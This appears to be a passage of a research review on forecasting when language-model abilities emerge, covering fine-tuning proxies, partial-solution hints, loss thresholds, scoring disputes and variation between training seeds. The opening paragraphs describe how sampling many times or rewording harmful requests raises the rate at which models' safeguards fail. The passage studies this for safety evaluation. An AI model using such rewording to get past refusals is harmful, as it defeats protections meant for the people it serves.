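Their results also show that a single answer reveals little. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, it complied with 1.6% of them. With 10,000 attempts per request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

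The biggest threat to the extrapolated tail is a change in the queries. Jones and colleagues assume that users will send more of the same kinds of queries as the test set, but attackers adapt to whatever works. Even small changes in wording can matter. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the best rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. A test set without that wording would have given a very different tail. Jones and colleagues also fit their line to only ten points and checked their forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, well short of the gap between a thousand test queries and billions of real ones.

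These methods also measure something different from what PassUntil measures. A model that almost always refuses to explain a dangerous procedure may still be able to explain it, so a rare harmful answer usually means that a safeguard failed. The tail predicts how often that will happen with the current model, not what a larger model will learn to do.

### Fine-tuning weaker models on the task

Another approach is to fine-tune a weak model on the task and see whether the ability appears. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuned models start to beat chance earlier in pre-training than prompted ones, and earlier still when fine-tuned on more data.

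They turned this pattern into a forecast. They assumed that a task score stays flat until the pre-training loss falls to some value E, and then rises in a straight line. They fine-tuned many saved versions of a small model on different amounts of data D, and fitted

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C.

Reducing D to the few examples that fit in a prompt then gives the loss at which an ordinary, prompted model should begin to succeed.

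Snell and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fitted the formula to versions of the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored at or close to chance, and checked it against the 7-billion and 13-billion models. On all four benchmarks, the forecast came within 0.1 nats of the true starting point (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural). When they held back later versions of the small model, they could forecast the starting point from models with 4.3 times less training compute on MMLU and 3.9 times less on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On the other two benchmarks, they could do so with only 1.9 and 2.3 times less, and forecasts from earlier versions often failed.

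An error of 0.1 nats is larger than it sounds. In a separate demonstration on a hard programming benchmark, where Meta's LLaMA 2 models scored below 0.2%, the method put the starting point about 0.15 nats beyond the 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers translated that into a model of about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check the forecast because Meta had not trained such a model.

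There is little follow-up evidence, and it is not encouraging. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, used the scores of a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model to predict how models with 13 and 32 billion parameters would do on reasoning tests. Those scores were among the worst of the seven predictors they compared. However, the study tested only the basic signal, not the full method, because it did not extrapolate across different amounts of fine-tuning data.

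It is also unclear whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has or teaches it from scratch, and Snell and colleagues leave the question open. Some of the gain is certainly trivial, because a model that has learned only the most common answer in the GSM8K training set gets 2.6% of the test right. If fine-tuning mostly teaches the ability, success after fine-tuning is weak evidence that a larger model will acquire it without fine-tuning, and the forecast depends entirely on the fitted curve continuing to hold.

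For some safety decisions the distinction hardly matters. Anyone who can download a model's weights can fine-tune it, so the fine-tuned score is itself a measure of the danger. Failure after serious fine-tuning is also much better evidence that a model lacks a capability than failure after prompting. This evidence is weakest for long tasks that combine many skills, where Snell and colleagues say narrow fine-tuning may not help much.

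### Giving part of the answer

An evaluator can also make the test easier without changing the model. van Adrichem and colleagues give models part of a worked solution and measure how the score rises with the amount of help. They tried three kinds of hint:

- Truncation shows the model the first part of the solution.
- Masking shows the whole solution with some of the words hidden.
- Logit mixing lets a stronger model that has seen the solution influence the choice of each token.

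More help turned out to act much like a larger model. The researchers therefore fitted a single formula to all their results:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L)·σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)).

Here C is the logarithm of training compute or parameter count, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. F, L and A set the floor and the two ends of the curve. To forecast a larger model's ordinary score, they enter its value of C and set H to zero.

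The Delphi models, an open family built to study scaling, score close to zero on GSM8K until training reaches about 10^22 computing operations. When shown half the words of the solution, models trained with a thousandth of that compute score above 7%. Using logit mixing on models trained with up to 10^20 operations, the researchers forecast the score of a model with 1,000 times as much compute to within 3 percentage points of its actual 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models without hints gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across five model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

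A good hint must be one that more capable models can use better. A hint that gives the model the final answer with probability H, and otherwise gives no help, fails this requirement. Accuracy is then H + (1 − H) × the original score, so all models that start at zero rise to H, and the hint doesn't show which is closer to succeeding.

The method can fail in the same way when a hint supplies what the model lacks. If the hard part of a task is finding the right approach, and the first half of the solution gives the approach away, scores with hints could climb steadily while the model still can't start on its own, and the forecast would be too early. Very weak models have the opposite problem, because they can't use the hints. Delphi models below 10^22 operations scored at most 12% with truncation, even when they saw the whole solution except the answer.

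Chance differences between training runs also affect the forecast error. The average error for Delphi with logit mixing was 3.3 points when the researchers trained several copies of the smaller models and averaged them, and 10.2 points with one copy of each. The headline results leave out any combination in which every model scored zero, so they don't show how often the method would forecast an ability that never appears. Van Adrichem and colleagues have not tried the method on tests of dangerous capabilities.

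Hints also help to compare weak models. Seven models that scored between 0.06% and 0.81% on a mathematics competition were almost impossible to rank from one attempt per problem. One attempt with a hint ranked them about as well as five without. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, ranking seven models by whether they succeeded at least once in 50 attempts gave an order almost unrelated to the ranking by average score, so it was unclear which order was right. A forecaster who samples heavily to find rare successes may therefore be measuring something different from ordinary performance.

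### Reading small models and base models

Small models that score near zero can still give a signal if researchers replace the score with a finer measure. In a method called rBridge, Koh and colleagues have a leading model write out its reasoning on each problem, then measure how well a small model predicts that text. They give more weight to tokens to which the leading model assigned high probability, which reduces the influence of formatting and phrasing.

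On MATH500, a set of competition math problems, a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy was noisy and drifted downwards as it trained on more data, while larger models trained on the same data improved steadily. But with rBridge, the small model's results predicted the accuracy of models with 13 and 32 billion parameters with an average error of 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points across six benchmarks.

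That error is small partly because the task was easier than forecasting a new model. To convert the small model's results into an accuracy, the researchers fitted a curve that included the large model's own scores at other points in its training. A developer planning its first model of that size has no such scores. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers did reuse a curve from one training dataset on another, but they still needed a model of that size to fit the curve. The method is better suited to choosing training data. Using models with fewer than 100 million parameters, it correctly ranked 80.8% of dataset pairs for a 1.2-billion-parameter model.

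Yu and colleagues study the coding agents that repeated sampling can't help with. They start from a run in which a leading agent fixed a software bug, replay it one step at a time, and run the task's tests after every change to the code. The first change that makes the tests pass is the decisive step. They then show a base model everything before that step and measure one of three things: how much probability the model gives to the decisive action, whether it can pick that action out from failed alternatives, or whether any of its own attempts to continue passes the tests. The earlier steps show the model how to issue commands, so trouble with the format no longer hides its other abilities.

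Using example runs from a separate benchmark, the three measures ranked ten base models in nearly the same order as the SWE-bench Verified scores of the finished agents that developers had built from them. The rank correlations were 0.96, 0.87 and 0.95 (1 means identical order), compared with −0.39 for HumanEval, the older programming test.

However, a ranking can suggest only that one base model will make a better agent than another, not whether either will reach a particular capability threshold. Starting at the decisive step also skips finding the bug and keeping track of a long task, which may be what a weaker model can't do. Finally, the method needs a successful run to replay, and for a dangerous task that no AI system has completed, a human expert would have to supply one. The method is therefore more useful for spotting which models are about to catch up with the leader than for warning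 about the leader itself.

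## Jumps that remain when the score is made smoother

Some apparent jumps remain after switching to a continuous score, so coarse scoring doesn't explain all of them. In several studies, an ability still seems absent up to some point and then starts to improve. But this is a change in slope rather than a sudden jump, and forecasters may or may not be able to predict where it will occur.

### A threshold in pre-training loss

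In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) trained 31 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and evaluated them all with the same 12 tests. They trained three of the models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested a saved version of each about every 43 billion tokens. The other 28 had between 300 million and 6 billion parameters and were trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens each.

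The researchers plotted scores against pre-training loss instead of model size. Models of different sizes scored nearly the same when their losses were equal, so a small model trained for a long time did about as well as a larger one trained briefly. On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. The 28 smaller runs all ended close to chance on these four tests, so a forecaster who had seen only those runs would have had no upward trend to extrapolate.

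To test whether the scoring rule had created the flat stretch, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability the model gave to the correct option. The threshold remained. They did not rescore the two GSM8K tests, where exact-match grading could be hiding early progress, so the evidence for a threshold under continuous scores comes from two multiple-choice exams.

The multiple-choice format probably doesn't explain why improvement on MMLU and C-Eval was delayed, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that the tests differ in difficulty, since RACE supplies the passage that each question is about, while MMLU and C-Eval require broad knowledge.

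### The dispute over the Brier score

One continuous score, the Brier score, did improve before the loss fell to the threshold of 2.2. It measures the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the correct answer. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the same score in 2023 to make jumps disappear, so its early improvement seems to support them.

Du and colleagues reply that a Brier score can improve without the model learning anything about the questions. On an exam with four options per question, each correct equally often, the score is the sum of the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the correct values, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower is better. A model that always gives option A a probability of 1 scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. A model that gives every option 0.25 scores 0.75 on every question.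 The second model's score is half as high because it is less overconfident, though neither model can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Only a score below 0.75 beats guessing, and the models in the study did not score below 0.75 until the loss had reached the threshold.

The same argument may undermine the 2023 result, in which Schaeffer and colleagues showed smooth Brier curves for four BIG-Bench tasks. Du and colleagues infer from the low scores that they had been divided by the number of options, which would put guessing at 0.25, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.16. If so, only the largest model beat guessing, and the smaller models improved smoothly mostly because they became less overconfident. The inference is plausible, but it depends on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues computed the scores.

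Du and colleagues also criticise an earlier study by Mengzhou Xia and others, which found that the probability of the correct option rose smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. The wrong options also became more probable, and the two separated only near the end of training. As a model becomes more fluent, it may give any well-formed answer a higher probability, right or wrong. A forecaster who uses a continuous score therefore needs to know what a model would score from learning the answer format alone, because improvement up to that baseline gives little reason to expect improvement beyond it.

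### Knowledge that only larger models store

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found a steeper change and proposed a mechanism for it. They invented biographies, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and mixed them into ordinary web text. They then varied the model's size and the biographies' share of the training text.

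With the share held fixed, small models recalled almost none of the facts. Above a certain size, accuracy rose quickly to more than 60%. Changing the share had a similar effect on a model with 70 million parameters:

| Biographies' share of training text | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7% |
| 35% | 28% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 45% | 58% |

These are averages over three training runs. The runs differed little (the standard deviation was about 3 points at most), so chance probably does not explain the pattern. Chance may explain the results of Zhao and colleagues, whose runs split into two clusters even under a continuous loss. Longer training barely helped. At a share of 20%, the model still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. Recall is an exact-match score, but the transitions also appeared in validation loss, which is continuous.

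Gu and colleagues explain this by competition for limited capacity. A model lowers its total loss most by storing whatever gives the largest reduction per unit of capacity. Let r be the biographies' share of the text and p the frequency of each fact within them. Storing one more unit of biography then lowers the total loss by rp. If the loss on web text follows a power law in capacity M, with exponent α and constant A, one more unit of web text lowers the total by (1 − r)AαM^−(α+1). This second quantity shrinks as the model grows, because the model has already learned the most useful patterns. The biographies become worth storing when the two are equal:

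rp = (1 − r)AαM^−(α+1).

Below that capacity, an ideal learner stores no biographies. Above it, all extra capacity goes to them until the model has stored every one. If the biographies would fill a twentieth of the model's capacity, growing the model by 5% takes it from storing none of them to storing all of them. On a graph with a logarithmic size axis this looks like a cliff, although the loss on the biographies falls in a steep straight line.

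The theory also predicts that the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is proportional to 1/M^(α+1). Gu and colleagues predicted an exponent of 1.28 from the loss on web text and measured 1.15 in the experiment. At the measured exponent, a model twice as large can learn facts that are about 2.2 times rarer. Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 followed a similar pattern on questions drawn from Wikipedia, with page views as a proxy for how often a fact appears in training data.

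Most of the experiments used small models and invented facts, but Gu and colleagues found similar transitions on two simple calculations, finding the slope of a line through two points and finding the largest of 30 numbers. They expect the effect to be less visible when a dataset mixes many kinds of knowledge, because each kind would have its own threshold. An ability that depends on a narrow body of rare text is more likely to show a sharp transition. They warn that testing small models on such a subject may reveal little or nothing about larger ones. Repeated sampling would not help if the small model had stored none of the facts. Some dangerous specialist knowledge may well be of this kind, though they did not test any.

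### Abrupt changes within a training run

Other continuous scores show abilities starting at different times during training. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) tested grammar with pairs of sentences, one correct and one not, and measured the difference between their log-probabilities. For most grammatical rules, this difference grew during the same part of training as accuracy. Improvement began at different points for different rules, while the overall training loss fell smoothly. The shared threshold that Du and colleagues found is therefore not a general law, and a forecaster cannot tell from the loss curve alone when each ability will begin.

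*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that performance on its own tests of how a model generalises swings back and forth during pre-training. The swings remain when the score is the probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one. The same models' performance on ten common benchmarks was stable. Ordinary benchmarks can therefore miss abrupt changes in behaviour, and one saved version of a model may be a poor guide to how the next one behaves.

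### Could in-context learning explain the thresholds?

Some apparent abilities may come from one skill that a model applies to many tasks. In 2024, Sheng Lu and colleagues argued that many supposed emergent abilities result from a combination of in-context learning (working out a task from examples in the prompt), memory and knowledge of language. *From Approximation to Emergence* accepts this account for some abilities and recommends removing the examples from the prompt before claiming emergence. If the score then falls to chance, larger models may simply be better at using examples. This would leave fewer separate jumps to explain but would not show that progress is gradual, because in-context learning itself depends on scale, according to Berti and colleagues. In-context learning cannot fully explain the threshold at a loss of 2.2 either, because Du and colleagues also put examples in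 the prompts for RACE and TriviaQA (a test of general knowledge), and scores on both improved from the start.

### Smooth scores that are still hard to predict

Even without a threshold, a continuous score can be difficult to forecast. In their 2024 study of multiple-choice tests, Schaeffer and colleagues traced most of the difficulty to the step that rescales a model's probabilities to cover only the listed options. This brings in the probabilities of the wrong options, which change with scale as well. An invented example with four options shows the effect:

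| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option, before rescaling | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Most tempting wrong option | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Each of the other two | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| Correct option, after rescaling | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The probability of the correct option triples at each step, which would be easy to extrapolate. But the medium model has also learned a common misconception, so its rescaled probability falls, its Brier score gets worse and it loses the mark. Replacing the mark with a Brier score makes the change less abrupt but no easier to predict.

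Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options usually rise together, but for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude. They suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong option on every question, and leave open whether such trends would extrapolate. Forecasting the unrescaled log-probability is simpler, but that score can improve while the model remains unable to choose between the options, which is the problem Du and colleagues identified.

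Continuous scores are more useful for easier decisions, such as which of two datasets to train on. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites results from DataDecide, a collection of models trained on 25 sets of text. Likelihood-based scores made five benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval, more than 80% predictable from runs with 0.01% of the target compute. DataDecide measures how often small models identify the better of two datasets, which requires only a ranking, not an estimate of how capable the larger model will be.

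### How often extrapolation works

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable trends. Scores followed a simple curve as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose suddenly. Only the last of these patterns is a jump, so the other 61% is not an estimate of how often abilities jump.

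Trends also changed with details of the method. The researchers compared models trained on two sets of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a question-answering test, the RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when loss was measured on ordinary web text, but the C4 models seemed to improve sooner when it was measured on code. Scores on another test, CommonsenseQA, followed a clean trend in one group's experiments and changed direction in another's. Some of the irregularity may arise because the models tested have too narrow a range of losses. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one group's models for this reason, but it did show one in the other group's models, whose losses covered a wider range. Lourie and colleagues drew on only two projects, so the 39% should not be taken as a rate for all benchmarks, but it is enough to show that a forecaster has to check each task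 before relying on its trend.

A more flexible method can predict accuracy better than a standard S-shaped curve. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on the histories of 144 training runs. Given the first 20% of a new run, it predicted later accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. The S-shaped curve had an error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss. About 90% of the improvement came from learning from past accuracy curves, and the rest from using the loss on individual tokens, which an average hides. The network also estimated its own uncertainty fairly well, with 77.6% of the results falling within its 80% intervals.

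This is good evidence that some supposed unpredictability came from assuming the wrong curve. However, the network forecasts the rest of a run that has already begun, so it would help a developer decide whether to pause training but not whether to start. It also covers only classification tasks. Its average error could be small even if it missed a rare jump, because most tasks show no sudden change at most times.

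Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, forecast what the best models can achieve with a given amount of pre-training compute. They fitted a curve to results from about 7,000 model versions, aiming for 98% of models to fall below it, then checked whether it held for models released in the following months. On four of six benchmarks, the share below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the target. On hard mathematics problems, newer models exceeded the curve more often than intended because the best score for the same compute kept rising. Improved post-training is a likely reason, since base models were already close to the curve on knowledge tests but far below it on mathematics.

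The best achievable score is a sensible quantity to forecast because it matters more for safety than the average. But even an error of 2 points can mean that 4% of models exceed the curve instead of 2%, and those are the models a safety team most needs to know about. Zhang and colleagues also tested newer models only within the range of compute that the older ones had covered, so their results show that the relationship can last over time but not that it extends to a much larger model.

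### Forecasting from a known threshold

A threshold that remains under a continuous score is evidence that coarse marking did not create it, but it does not show that the ability arrived all at once. Du and colleagues saw scores climb gradually once the loss fell below 2.2. In their formula, performance is zero while the loss is above a threshold η and rises as the loss falls below it. If the rise starts from zero, the curve changes slope abruptly at η but does not jump.

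A known threshold can make a forecast possible. With the amount of training data fixed, suppose the loss falls with the number of parameters N as

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α,

where L∞ is a floor that no model can get below. The ability should then appear at

N = N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α).

Small errors in the loss cause large errors in the predicted model size. Suppose the estimated threshold η is 2.2, the floor L∞ is 1.7 and α is 0.3. If the true threshold is 2.1, the gap above the floor is 0.4 instead of 0.5, and the required model is 2.1 times larger. Underestimating the floor by 0.1 has the same effect.

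That floor is hard to estimate from small models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. Laws fitted to separate sets of 128 runs at each size were similar near the data but had very different floors. The paper also found that small models are much more sensitive than large ones to training settings such as the learning rate. With 4 combinations of settings at each size, no scaling law was visible, and it took 256 to get an accurate one. Poor tuning could therefore create a false jump. If a developer's small models are badly tuned and its large model is less sensitive to tuning, the large one will seem to have improved more than scale alone would explain.

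The forecast also depends on keeping the training data the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that models with equal loss have similar capabilities when they are trained on the same data, even if their size or design differs, but that this no longer holds when the data changes. The value of 2.2 applies to one mixture of text and one tokenizer, so another developer cannot adopt it as a warning level. Du and colleagues also could not confirm it in other model families, because the largest model in the open Pythia family never rose above chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and Meta had not released the intermediate versions of LLaMA.

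A threshold is hardest to locate when no model has yet shown the ability. Du and colleagues located theirs only because three of their models crossed it, and nothing in their smaller runs indicated where it would be. Fine-tuning weaker models, as Snell and colleagues did, is one way to estimate a threshold beforehand, but their typical error of up to 0.1 in loss could double or halve the predicted model size in the example above. A developer that has already seen the ability appear has a better estimate of the threshold, but has to find it again if it changes its training data.

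## Differences between training runs of the same size

Training a model involves chance. Developers arbitrarily pick a number called the random seed, which sets the starting values of the parameters and usually the order of the training data. On most graphs of score against model size, each point comes from a single run. Zhao and colleagues argue that such a graph can show a sudden jump even if a run's chance of success rises only gradually with size.

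### How luck can look like a threshold

Suppose every run either learns a skill and scores 80% or doesn't and scores zero. The chance of learning it rises from 10% at the smallest of five model sizes to 90% at the largest. The last three columns show what three developers might see if each trained one model per size.

| Model size | Chance of success | Average score | Most common score | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
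|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 24% | 0% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 40% | 0% or 80% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| 4 | 70% | 56% | 80% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 90% | 72% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The average rises by 16 points at every step, and the most common score jumps once, in the middle. A developer with one run per size has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump, which can come at any of the four steps. The developer has a 41% chance of seeing a larger model fail after a smaller one has succeeded, as developer C did. In the remaining 2% of cases, all five models get the same score.

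These leaps would remain under a finer score, because each model either has learned the skill or hasn't. But developers A and B would disagree about the size at which the skill appears, and both would be wrong to think that size alone determined this.

### Counting and addition

To see the full spread of outcomes, Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models from scratch at each size, with different random seeds. For addition, they used 200 seeds per size, and trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. For counting from one number to another, they used 250 seeds per size, and trained the models on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60. They varied the number of layers separately from the number of attention heads per layer (a head is a component that picks out relevant earlier tokens).

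At many model sizes, the addition runs fell into two clusters, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly could not. The most common accuracy jumped at a certain size. The average accuracy across all runs rose more smoothly, as did the share of runs scoring above 20% and those runs' average score, except between two and three layers.

The paper also plots a curve for each seed number across model sizes, and one seed's curve leaps suddenly while another's is nearly straight. These curves are much weaker evidence than the clusters at a fixed size because, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, the same seed number produces unrelated starting values in models of different sizes. Each curve is therefore a series of separate draws, like the developers' results in the table, and among 250 such curves a few will look extreme.

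On the counting task, adding heads at first lowered the average score, which recovered only in wider models. Among runs that scored above 50%, the average rose throughout. The overall average dipped because runs became less likely to succeed. A forecaster who saw only that average could easily mistake the dip for a decline in what successful models can do.

### Two clusters under a continuous loss

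Exact-match scoring could have created the clusters by exaggerating small differences between runs. To test this, Zhao and colleagues took the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer and averaged it over all the answers, which gives a measure that changes smoothly with the model's probabilities. The addition runs still formed two clusters, although the failed runs on the counting task were more spread out.

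A larger test used MMLU. Training many language models from scratch would have cost too much, so the researchers took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open half-billion-parameter model, and replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random values. They then trained it further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, using 80 different reinitialisations for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero. With 10%, some stayed near zero and others reached 25%, the score expected from guessing, or more. When MMLU questions made up more than 20% of the mixture, all the runs scored around or above 25%.

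The loss on MMLU also formed separate clusters at the 10% mixture. Zhao and colleagues checked this with Hartigan's dip test, which finds the single-peaked distribution closest to the data and measures the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. They found p < 0.001, meaning that a single-peaked distribution would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand samples. The weakest runs also formed clusters in loss that were not visible in accuracy, because they all scored close to zero.

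The distribution of training loss across the 80 seeds, by contrast, had a single smooth peak. This complicates forecasts based on loss. Lourie and colleagues rely on the rule that equal loss means equal capability, but that rule may fail near a breakthrough unless the successful runs were all among those with the lowest loss.

The clusters of MMLU scores differed mostly in whether a run had learned the answer format, rather than in knowledge, because a score near zero means that a model did not produce valid answers. The comparison between model sizes is less controlled than the one between mixtures. At the 10% mixture, all the runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around or above chance, but they went through the data five times and the smaller model only twice. The paper is also inconsistent about the number of runs per mixture for the larger model, giving 80 in the main text and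 20 in the appendix. Finally, every run started from the same pre-trained lower layers, so the experiment tests how randomness affects the recovery of a damaged skill, which may differ from how it affects learning the skill for the first time.

Other evidence suggests that the answer format matters in ordinary pre-training too. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting values. The models averaged 25.9% on MMLU, barely above chance, when they had to choose a letter from A to D, but 37.5% when they were scored on the text of each answer. A single 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the lettered version jumped after about 800 billion tokens, and so did its continuous score. These results suggest that, despite Du and colleagues' doubts, format can lower MMLU scores, and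 that a sudden rise on MMLU may reflect little new knowledge.

### When success becomes possible and when it becomes usual

Some discontinuities remain in Zhao and colleagues' analysis. In the addition experiments, no model at the smallest sizes could handle the longer sums. Highly successful runs appeared suddenly once models had three layers, or two heads per layer, a point the researchers call the minimum capacity for the task. These runs formed a separate cluster as soon as they appeared, rather than gradually pulling away from the rest. Most runs did not succeed until models were larger still.

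Ordinary test results did not reveal this limit. In the counting task, one-layer models were almost perfect on the lengths they had trained on, but none could count beyond those lengths, however wide the layer was.

We can't easily tell how abrupt the change was, because there were no intermediate sizes to test. A model can't have two and a half layers, and going from one head to two doubles the width. The 200 failures also don't prove that success is impossible, because a success rate of up to about 1.5% would still be plausible. Adding one layer to a hundred-layer model is a much smaller change, so the equivalent limit might be less sharp there.

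A model that is large enough to learn an ability will probably still fail to learn it in a single training run if it is smaller than the size at which most runs succeed. The critical scales that Wei and colleagues read off published graphs could therefore be well above the smallest sizes at which a model can succeed. If Zhao and colleagues are right, a failed run does not show that a model of that size is too small to be dangerous.

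### Lasting failures and late successes

Some runs fail because they settle on the wrong solution. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions. Every training question fitted two rules: move the first auxiliary verb, or move the main one. Only the second rule is correct in English, as in "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" On new sentences where the two rules gave different answers, models with three layers scored about 70%. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored zero because they consistently applied the wrong rule. More training on the same questions would do little to correct these models, since the wrong rule already fits those questions.

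This experiment also shows that the chance of success can change abruptly. As the researchers added sentences whose structure favoured the correct rule, the average score jumped from near zero to 80% when those sentences reached 10% of the relevant data. At that point, some seeds still scored zero and the rest scored between 80% and 100%. Even a developer who averaged over 80 runs per data mixture would therefore have seen a sharp rise.

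Other runs may not have learned the skill yet. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for this in ten seeds of the Pythia models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Pythia includes many saved versions from each training run. One task was to copy the end of a sequence that had already appeared in the prompt. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten seeds did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Seeds learned it at different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

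The probability of the correct token also rose sharply between neighbouring saved versions of the model, so pass-or-fail scoring did not cause the jumps. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the version just after a jump into the version just before it. This produced most of the improvement, which is good evidence that the jump came from a change inside the model.

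This is the closest thing to an independent replication of Zhao and colleagues' result in ordinary pre-training, but it concerns very simple skills, and the main results for each task rest on a single prompt. When the researchers tried several copying prompts, the same model often learned them at different times, and only seven of the ten largest models solved them all. Scores on a benchmark with many questions would therefore probably rise less abruptly than the single-prompt curves.

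If failures are only delays, training for longer will turn some of them into successes. Suppose a model that has not yet learned a skill has the same small chance of learning it at every step, and that this takes T steps on average. The chance that it has learned the skill by step S is

1 − exp(−S/T).

A run has a 39% chance of success if it stops at half the average time, 63% at the average time, and 86% at twice the average. If the average time falls gradually as models grow, the share of runs that succeed by a fixed stopping point rises gradually. Zhao and colleagues trained their counting and addition models until they had fully learned the training task, so more training probably would not have fixed most of those failures.

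Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, disputes that the timing is random. In six models, an earlier internal change predicted when one well-known circuit would appear, with a median error of 5%. Those models differed in size or training data, not in seed, so the result does not contradict the variation between seeds. The timing could depend on chance early in training and still become predictable later.

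### How far the pattern extends

Most measurements of whole benchmarks show much less variation. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied the same five sizes and ten seeds of Pythia that Baherwani and colleagues used. Average accuracy was generally consistent between seeds, and the paper identified only two outliers among the 50 runs, both with 410 million parameters.

The two studies are compatible because an average can be stable while individual skills are not. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how well different seeds' answers to the same questions agreed, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was only about 0.5 by the end of training. Their outlier test, which flags runs more than two standard deviations from the average, would also miss an even split between success and failure, because every run would then be only about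 one standard deviation away. And there was no breakthrough to study on the four hardest tests, where all the models performed at chance.

The same problem limits the evidence from larger models. In Madaan and colleagues' ten 7-billion-parameter runs, the standard deviation between seeds was at most about 2 points on every benchmark. Zhao and colleagues cite this study as evidence that results can vary widely even in larger models, but most of its figures show little variation. However, the models were guessing on lettered MMLU and scored only 4.1% on GSM8K. A fair test would need repeated runs of a model that is about to improve sharply. Madaan and colleagues trained only one 13-billion-parameter model, the one whose MMLU score jumped, so nobody knows whether other seeds would have jumped at the same point.

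*Physics of Language Models* (2025) found more variation in smaller models. Across eight random seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, accuracy on some benchmarks varied greatly, even when the training data order was fixed.

Fine-tuning is cheaper to repeat, and there the evidence is mixed:

- *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) fine-tuned an agent that operates a computer. In the hardest setting, about 60% of runs clustered around a success rate of 0.80 and 40% around 0.09. With only ten runs, the dip test gave p = 0.07, which misses the usual 0.05 standard although the paper treats it as evidence of two clusters. Changing the training seed accounted for at most 10% of the variation, and the choice of training examples mattered more.
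- *Below the Noise Floor* (2026) reports two clusters when small models learn to imitate larger ones, but used only three to six seeds per condition.
- *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variation between fine-tuning runs was roughly twice as large as the error bar researchers usually quote.
- *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code by reinforcement learning, with three seeds per setting. The standard deviation was about 0.5 points or less at 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1 point at 7 billion, with no sign of a split.

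Three seeds could easily miss a rare failure. If one run in ten fails, all three will succeed 73% of the time. The last result still shows that larger models do not always vary widely.

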